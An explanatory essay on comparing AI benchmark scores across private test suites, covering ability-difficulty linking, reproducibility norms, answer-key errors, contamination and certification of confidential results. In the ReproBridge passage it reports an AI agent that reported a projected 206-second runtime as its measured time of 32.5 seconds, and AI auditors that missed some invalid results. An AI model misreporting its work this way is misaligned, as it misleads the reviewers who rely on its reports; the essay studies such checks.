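Here $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha$ sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Solving for ability gives

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Call the invented company's suite P and its rival's suite Q. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can give P a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Two older models, which serve as links, take both suites:

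| Model | Score on P | Score on Q | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link model 1 | 27% | 12% | 130 |
| Link model 2 | 50% | 27% | 140 |
| Company's new model | 62.5% | Not tested | 145 |
| Rival's new model | Not tested | 50% | 150 |

The scores on P place the link models at abilities of 130 and 140. Their scores on Q then determine Q's slope and difficulty. The quantity $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ is about −2 for the first model's score of 12 percent and about −1 for the second's 27 percent. It rises by 1 as ability rises by 10, so Q's slope is also 0.1. At that slope, a value of −1 puts the second model 10 points below Q's difficulty, which is therefore 150.

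The new models can now go on the same scale. The company's model has an ability of about 145, and its rival's model has an ability of 150. The rival's model has the higher ability despite its lower score because its test was harder. The rival's model should score about 73 percent on suite P.

That lead is less certain than it looks in the table. With 40 tasks in each suite, its standard error is about 6 points, even assuming the slopes are exactly right. Around two fifths of the variance comes from the link models' scores. Testing more link models would reduce that part, but only more tasks would reduce the rest.

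### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), was a collaboration with researchers at Google DeepMind, which also funded it. Epoch says it has full rights over the index, and it has made the code public.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the software estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together, and gives a range of plausible values for each. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, because its ability is hard to estimate precisely from scores near zero or 100 percent.

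The index gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A 10-point difference in scores therefore reflects a much larger difference in ability on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI.

Linking doesn't correct bad data. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may report only their most flattering results and can optimise their models for particular benchmarks. Epoch counters selective reporting by including its own runs and independent leaderboards, but it has no complete remedy for models optimised for particular benchmarks.

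### The assumption of a single ability

The method assumes that all the benchmarks measure one underlying ability, and there is decent evidence that they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

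A single number leaves out some of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in the scores and a second of borderline significance, which Epoch named after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that rate high on the second component tend to be good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics.

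A pattern like this can bias a link between two companies' scores. Suppose suite Q consists of agentic tasks, suite P doesn't, and both link models are Claude models. The link models would do unusually well on Q, so the calculation would make Q look easier than it is for other models. It would then underrate the rival's new model based on its Q score. Using link models from several companies would reduce the bias.

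Private suites probably fit the assumption less well than public ones. A company writes tests for the skills it wants its models to have, then works on those skills, so its models may improve much faster on its own suite than at anything else.

### Suites that only the owner's models have taken

Without shared models there is no link at all. Suppose only the company's models have taken P, only the rival's have taken Q, and the two groups have no other test in common. Add any number $k$ to the ability of all the company's models and to the difficulty of P. The expected scores stay the same, because

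$$\alpha\big[(C+k)-(D+k)\big] = \alpha(C-D)$$

The scores would look identical whether the company's models were 5 points behind the rival's or 50 ahead. Testing more of the company's own models wouldn't help, since the same $k$ would apply to each.

In practice, both companies' models also take public tests, which can link them indirectly. But the comparison then comes from the public tests, and the private suite, P, adds little. If the company had trained all its models on tasks like those in P, they would do better on P, and the calculation would rate P as easier.

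Anthropic's private scores appear difficult to compare with outside results. According to the method notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company keeps its own index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. This index overlaps only sparsely with Epoch's public data. Anthropic's Automation Index can't be linked to that data even in principle, because it describes work inside the company and isn't a test that another model could take.

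Open-weight models would be the most practical way to link scores from different private suites. Two companies could agree on several of these models in advance, run them through their own suites on their own machines, and publish the scores next to those of their own models. Neither would have to show its tasks to the other. The strongest open models trail the closed ones by only months on the UK institute's cyber tasks, so they should solve enough of a hard suite for their scores to be informative.

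The companies would still have to run the link models well. A harness that suits the owner's model but hampers the others would lower the link models' scores, which would make the suite look harder than it is and place the owner's model too high on the shared scale. A harness can also lower scores by accident. In the institutes' first attempt at GSM8K, Singapore's software lowered an open model's score by 6 points. To catch such errors, an outsider would need to read a sample of the link models' logs under an access agreement.

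## Whether secret tests meet scientific norms of reproducibility

An outsider can catch mistakes by reading a sample of a company's logs, but that doesn't repeat the measurement. Scientists usually expect that someone could repeat it. How far a secret test falls short of that expectation depends on what counts as repeating a result.

The usual American definitions come from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which a committee wrote at the direction of Congress. Researchers reproduce a result when they get consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. They replicate it when they collect new data to answer the same question and get a consistent answer. The committee also defined generalizability as how far a result applies in other settings or populations.

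By these definitions, a team that ran the invented company's model on the same 40 tasks, with the same harness and answer key, and got 25 right would have reproduced the score, though AI evaluators often call this a full replication. A team that wrote 40 new tasks of the same kind and got a similar score would have replicated it. Secrecy prevents reproduction by anyone to whom the company doesn't give access. It makes replication harder but doesn't rule it out, because a good description of the tasks may be enough to write similar ones. But if the score on the new tasks is 45 percent, nobody can tell whether the company's score was wrong or the new tasks were harder.

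The committee wrote that others need a study's data and code to reproduce it, and that proprietary material makes this harder. But it didn't treat secret data as disqualifying, and it asked journal editors to ensure reproducibility "to the extent ethically and legally possible". Allison's (2019) slides about the report list nonpublic data, code and hardware among the reasons full reproducibility isn't always possible.

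### What the conferences require

Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, and NeurIPS, one of the largest, has the most detailed rules on benchmarks. Its FAQ for authors (NeurIPS, 2026) says they may keep a holdout set private to avoid contamination, but they must describe it, and the part they release should be the main contribution. Authors may restrict access to a dataset only when the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical records, and only through a procedure open to a large section of the public. Using such a procedure to restrict access for other reasons is grounds for rejection.

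NeurIPS lets authors keep a new dataset behind a private link during review. They must make it public by the deadline for the final version, or NeurIPS may remove the paper from the proceedings. The call for papers also requires code when the main contribution is a benchmark suite. The reviewing guidelines are slightly less strict, strongly encouraging code for new benchmarks but letting authors justify leaving it out. Still, NeurIPS tells reviewers to ask whether another team could rerun the benchmark from the paper.

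The invented company's suite would fail these rules because it has no public part. FrontierMath would also have trouble meeting them, since only 12 of its original 350 problems are public.

Other conferences leave more to reviewers. ICML encourages authors to submit code and considers its availability when choosing papers, but its author instructions for 2026 contain no rule on hidden test sets. ICLR recommends but does not require a paragraph on reproducibility. IJCAI accepts that data and code may be proprietary but expects results to be "reproducible in principle", meaning authors must describe an algorithm well enough for others to rebuild it. A company could describe a secret suite in that much detail, but anyone who rebuilt it would end up with different tasks.

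The conferences' rules don't bind a company that announces a score in a blog post. They still show what researchers ask of each other, and NeurIPS asks for much more than most private suites offer.

### "A report, not a finding"

Some scientists would say that a result nobody outside can repeat is only a report. Their argument applies even if the company is honest, because every measurement contains mistakes that its makers can't see, and people who doubt a result look for mistakes where its makers wouldn't. If only the company can examine the test, readers learn what the company believes about its model but can't check it for themselves.

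Outsiders can check the official answers to a public test. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public expert-level questions and a further private set for detecting over-fitting. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, reported on its check of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. An agent searched for published evidence on each answer, and independent experts helped to judge it. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent, while the remaining 20 percent depended on interpretation.

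FutureHouse didn't need anyone's permission to check the benchmark. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's makers, then ran its own check and estimated the error rate at 18 percent. That still differs from FutureHouse's estimate, but anyone who knows enough chemistry can read the disputed questions and decide who is right. *HLE-Verified* (2026) has since classified the benchmark's faults. Some questions give too little information to determine an answer, some official answers cover only part of the question, and later theoretical results can invalidate a problem that was once sound.

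According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts who originally vetted the questions spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check the answers fully. The way the makers chose questions probably made things worse. They wanted questions that the leading models of the time would fail, and a model will nearly always "fail" a question whose recorded answer is wrong. Suppose that a share $e$ of the submitted questions have wrong answers, that models never match a wrong answer, and that they solve a share $p$ of the sound questions. If the makers keep only questions that the models fail, the share of faulty questions in the finished test is

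$$f = \frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-p)}$$

If 8 percent of submissions are faulty and models solve 80 percent of the sound ones, $f$ is 30 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show that a test can contain many errors even when its writers rarely make them. A company that fills a private suite with tasks its current model fails will concentrate errors in the same way, and outside groups like FutureHouse won't be able to find them because the tasks are secret.

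OpenAI found a similar concentration in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it reported an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had tests that rejected correct solutions, so at least 16 percent of the full set of 500 tasks was faulty. OpenAI had helped create the set in 2024, but an outsider could have done the same audit. OpenAI has also found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind.

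Publishing a test lets other people look for errors, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will do so quickly. FutureHouse published its review about six months after the exam came out, but the faults in SWE-bench Verified went largely unreported for a year and a half, although hundreds of engineers worked with the set. That is almost as long as Epoch took to find the errors in FrontierMath, where outsiders couldn't help.

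### What happens when the code is public

If publication made results repeatable, papers with released code should reproduce nearly every time. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReproBridge* on ICML 2026 spotlight papers. Of 742 such papers, 241 came with code and weren't purely theoretical. The team drew 50 at random, then dropped 14 because material was missing, the experiments needed too much computing, or they relied on closed models. The remaining 36 papers reported 1,463 measurements in their main tables that the team could try to reproduce.

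Five people were to rerun each experiment on separate servers, starting from the same version of the authors' code. They could use AI coding agents, but they had to inspect the scripts and settings themselves, and they couldn't adjust a procedure until its result approached the published one. The published score counted as compatible if it fell within

$$\bar{x} \pm \max\left(2.78\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}},\; 0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right)$$

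where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the five reruns and $s$ their standard deviation. The first term gives a 95 percent prediction interval, the range in which a sixth run of the same experiment should fall. The second stops the interval from shrinking to almost nothing when the five reruns agree perfectly. If the reruns gave 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 percent, any published score from 67.2 to 76.8 would pass.

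| Outcome | Measurements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible, and the reruns varied little | 701 | 47.9% |
| Compatible, but the reruns varied by more than a tenth of the published score | 328 | 22.4% |
| Ran, but gave an incompatible number | 183 | 12.5% |
| Wouldn't run, because of missing material, dependencies or defects | 186 | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

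The first two rows add up to 1,029 measurements, or 70.3 percent. This figure is generous in some ways, because noisy experiments get wide intervals and so pass more easily, and because the sample contained only well-regarded papers with released code. Hicsonmez and colleagues, in the paper discussed below, count code for only 40 to 50 percent of papers at the leading conferences. But when the experiments ran, 85 percent of the published scores were compatible, so missing pieces were a more common problem than wrong numbers.

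Many of the failures had small causes. One paper's code silently gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An AI agent that ran the code as released got an error measure of 8.9, while the paper reported 2.3. Another run with repaired code got 2.29. Another paper didn't specify whether to add or average four distances, and an agent that added them got 60 instead of 15.

Wang and colleagues then had AI agents record what they learned while getting each paper's experiments to work, in a package of repaired code, installation steps, scripts and a guide. On the 1,029 compatible measurements, new agents succeeded on average 76.4 percent of the time when they started from the original code and 92.6 percent when they started from the package. The owner of a private suite could prepare the same sort of package for a vetted reviewer, which would make a rerun less likely to fail for trivial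 reasons.

Three in ten of the public measurements in ReproBridge didn't reproduce, which weakens the claim that publication turns a report into a finding. But publication lets anyone learn which measurements failed and often why, and nobody could produce the corresponding table for private AI suites. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the conference's long-running reproducibility challenge is now an official track, and a well-documented failure to reproduce a result counts as a contribution.

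A few scientists reject the norm of reproducibility itself. The computer scientist Chris Drummond has argued that reproducibility isn't essential to science, and that requiring code submission would reduce the acceptance of papers to narrow technical criteria. His objection has some force for papers whose value lies in an idea, but less for an announcement that only reports a score.

### Publishing a test can spoil it

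Defenders of secrecy point out that the usual norms depend on data being publishable without changing the thing measured. An economist who publishes a table of past wages doesn't change what anyone earned. If the invented company publishes its 40 tasks, the next model may be trained on them, and the test will then measure something else.

Suppose that has happened, and a model has memorised the answers to 15 of the 40 tasks. It can solve 40 percent of such tasks by its own ability, so it gets 10 of the other 25. Its score is

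$$\frac{15 + 0.4 \times 25}{40} = 62.5\%$$

Anyone can download the tasks, run the model and reproduce its score of 25 out of 40, but that score overstates the model's ability by more than 22 points. Defenders of secret tests would rather have an accurate score than a reproducible one if they had to choose.

When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. A private test set would not have leaked in this way.

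Secrecy protects against only one cause of invalid scores, and it makes others harder to find. Errors in FrontierMath's answer key lowered every model's score for a year and a half. Secrecy also can't keep the tasks from a developer that owns them. Even where a third party holds the answers, researchers find other ways to raise their scores. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe a pattern from their own experience in semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. Researchers use undisclosed extra processing to improve their results on a benchmark with hidden answers. The plain version of their method, which they present on a public dataset, reproduces without trouble.

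The need to keep models from training on test tasks justifies less secrecy than companies practise. A model can't have trained on tasks that became public after its training ended, so releasing them later can't make its score wrong. The owner does lose the use of those tasks for testing future models, which is a good reason to delay their release but a poor reason to keep them secret forever. It doesn't justify withholding the harness, the number of attempts or the margin of error.

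### Checking what can be checked

In their September 2026 paper, Hicsonmez and colleagues observe that many authors won't or can't release everything. The share of papers with public code at five leading conferences fell in 2025 after years of growth. They would have conferences check smaller things rather than insist on full reproducibility, and publish the results next to each paper.

One proposal has two checks. In one, authors submit the logs that their software recorded during training and testing, and a reviewer looks for contradictions with the paper. In the other, authors submit the model's saved outputs and the program that scores them. A reviewer reads the program, runs it and compares the result with the published number. Five experienced reviewers who tried this needed about 5 minutes for a short program and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. Each check ends in a public rating: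 consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable.

For a private AI suite, a reviewer could use logs to establish which model ran and in which harness, provided the logs are genuine. Rerunning the scoring would catch arithmetic errors, and reading the scoring program might well reveal a rule that rejects "96.12" because the answer key has more decimal places. None of these checks requires running the model again, so they would work even after the company had withdrawn it.

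Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't prevent an author from forging the output files, and that logs don't rule out leaked data or a model that looks up stored answers by each item's identifier. They say that a good rating doesn't certify full reproducibility or the authenticity of the outputs. They hope the checks will make cheating harder, and less forgivable once discovered.

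The ReproBridge study offers some evidence on how well such checks work. Two people examined 818 results that AI agents had produced while reproducing papers, and judged 39 of them invalid. In one case, an agent had timed a run at 32.5 seconds but reported 206, its projection for a larger dataset. The measured times would also have counted as compatible, so the reviewers couldn't have found the problem from the numbers alone and relied on the execution records. Two AI auditors given the same evidence missed 8 and 15 of the 39. Records therefore reveal problems that matching scores don't, but a reviewer who reads them will miss some, even when nobody has tried very carefully to hide them.

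The proposal has a gap for private suites. Authors may decline to provide the material if they justify it, and the accepted reasons include hidden-test servers and private data. The exemption makes sense for a hidden-test server, because its operator computes the score and the authors can't tamper with it. A company that tests its own model on its own tasks has no such operator. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest that reviewers may give experiments on private data less weight, which is reasonable, but these experiments would benefit most from the checks. They don't accept copyright as an excuse, because reviewers already promise confidentiality. A few vetted reviewers could read secret tasks on the same principle, though sending the tasks to ordinary conference reviewers would soon make them public.

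They also describe a stronger arrangement, in which authors upload their code, model and data to an independent server that runs everything and writes a report. They think this arrangement is unlikely in the near future because the server would be expensive to secure and maintain. The double-blind pilot of 2026 did much of this for one small model but published no score.

This view is the best of the three at describing the checks that evaluators already perform, because it doesn't force a choice between "verified" and "unverified". But readers may take any favourable rating as an endorsement of the whole result, so a rating is useful only if it specifies what the reviewers checked. A company could advertise that reviewers had found its logs consistent, and few customers would ask whether anyone had looked at the tasks.

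### How economists certify results from confidential data

Economists have faced this problem for longer. Many of them work with tax records or company accounts that the law forbids them to publish. Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues (2019), in *Certify reproducibility with confidential data*, described a French solution in the journal *Science*. It involves CASD, a centre that gives approved researchers secure access to government data, and cascad, an agency that certifies results. The procedure works roughly like this:

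1. A researcher gets permission to use the data and analyses it on CASD's machines. The data never leaves them.
2. The researcher sends cascad the article and the code, and asks for a certificate.
3. A reviewer from cascad, who has separate permission to use the data, gets a copy of the researcher's working environment with the same data, code and software.
4. The reviewer runs the code and compares the output with the tables and figures in the article.
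5. The agency writes a report and issues a certificate with a grade. The researcher can send it to a journal along with the article.

When an outside certifier reruns a researcher's code on confidential tax records, readers never see the records, but they know that someone with no stake in the result has repeated the calculation. This is reproduction in the Academies' terms, carried out by one outsider on everyone's behalf. An AI certifier could do the same for a private suite, with the tasks as the data and the harness as the code.

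The analogy fails first because the two cases differ in who controls the data. A government office collected the French records, and the researcher can't edit them to suit a conclusion. The hypothetical company wrote its own tasks and could drop the ones its model failed before the certifier arrived. Publishing a fingerprint of the suite before the test would address that. Other economists can also apply for access to the French data and try a different analysis, so a certificate isn't the only check on the French research, whereas nobody can apply for access to the company's tasks.

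The model is a bigger problem. An economist's code is a text file, and with the same software it should give the same estimates in ten years. A commercial model runs on its developer's servers, and the developer may update it, replace it or switch it off. The version of o3 that scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 was never on sale, so a certifier could not have tested it the following summer. Certifiers would have to test a model around the time its score was announced, or the developer would have to keep the exact weights and the software that ran them.

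Even with the same weights, a model's answers vary from run to run. The Academies' committee expected near-exact agreement in many reproductions, but an AI certifier would need a tolerance, and ReproBridge's prediction interval would be too wide for a small suite. On Miller's assumptions, scores from repeated runs of 40 tasks have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so the interval from five reruns would extend about 20 points to each side. A company that claimed 62.5 percent would typically get its certificate even if its model averaged 45 percent. It would be better for the company to publish the average of five runs and for the certifier to compare it with the average of five of its own. The two averages would then seldom differ by more than about 8 points by chance, and the certifier could question any larger difference.

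A certificate also doesn't establish the quality of the data. If a tax office recorded incomes wrongly, cascad's reviewer would reproduce the wrong estimates exactly, just as reruns of FrontierMath repeated the effects of its faulty answer key. Someone would have to review the tasks separately.

### Releasing retired tasks

Owners could keep each batch of tasks secret while it is in use, then publish it with the answer key for everyone to review and replace it with new tasks. A cryptographic fingerprint of the batch, published at the start, would prove that the old scores came from those tasks.

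The owner should also publish the answers that models gave. Outsiders could then regrade an old test after finding a mistake in the answer key, even if the model no longer existed. Epoch did this kind of regrading internally in January 2026. Regrading works only when the question itself was sound.

Reviewers can get too favorable a picture of a secret test if its owner retires and publishes only the tasks that models now solve. Those tasks no longer distinguish one model from another, so they are the natural ones to retire, but they are also the most likely to have correct answer keys. If a suite has 40 tasks, 10 of them with wrong keys, models might solve 20 of the 30 sound ones. Reviewers would find almost nothing wrong with those 20 once they were published. The 20 that stayed secret would include all 10 faulty tasks, raising the error rate in the live test from 25 to 50 percent. Retiring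 tasks at random, or the whole suite at once, avoids this.

New tasks will differ in difficulty from the old ones, which breaks any trend in scores. The owner can connect the two batches by running several models on both while those models are still available, just as link models can connect two companies' suites. Both the new tasks and the extra runs cost money, and METR, whose tasks are expensive to make, might not be able to afford regular replacement. Tasks that would help an attacker can never be made public, though a government institute could show retired ones to a counterpart abroad.

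For the best-known suites, waiting a year before publishing the tasks would usually be enough, because tests quickly stop separating the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3 did so within eight months. The case for release is even stronger for the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, on which the newest models from three companies all score 98.5 percent. If ARC Prize published them, people could check whether the last one or two tasks are hard or have wrong answers. ARC Prize would lose little except the ability to list more near-perfect scores.

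FrontierMath's Tier 4 is nearly used up as well, since the best model solved all but one of its private problems in its reported run. But Epoch would need OpenAI's permission to publish the problems. An evaluator that wants to eventually publish its tasks has to agree on this with its funder before writing any of them.
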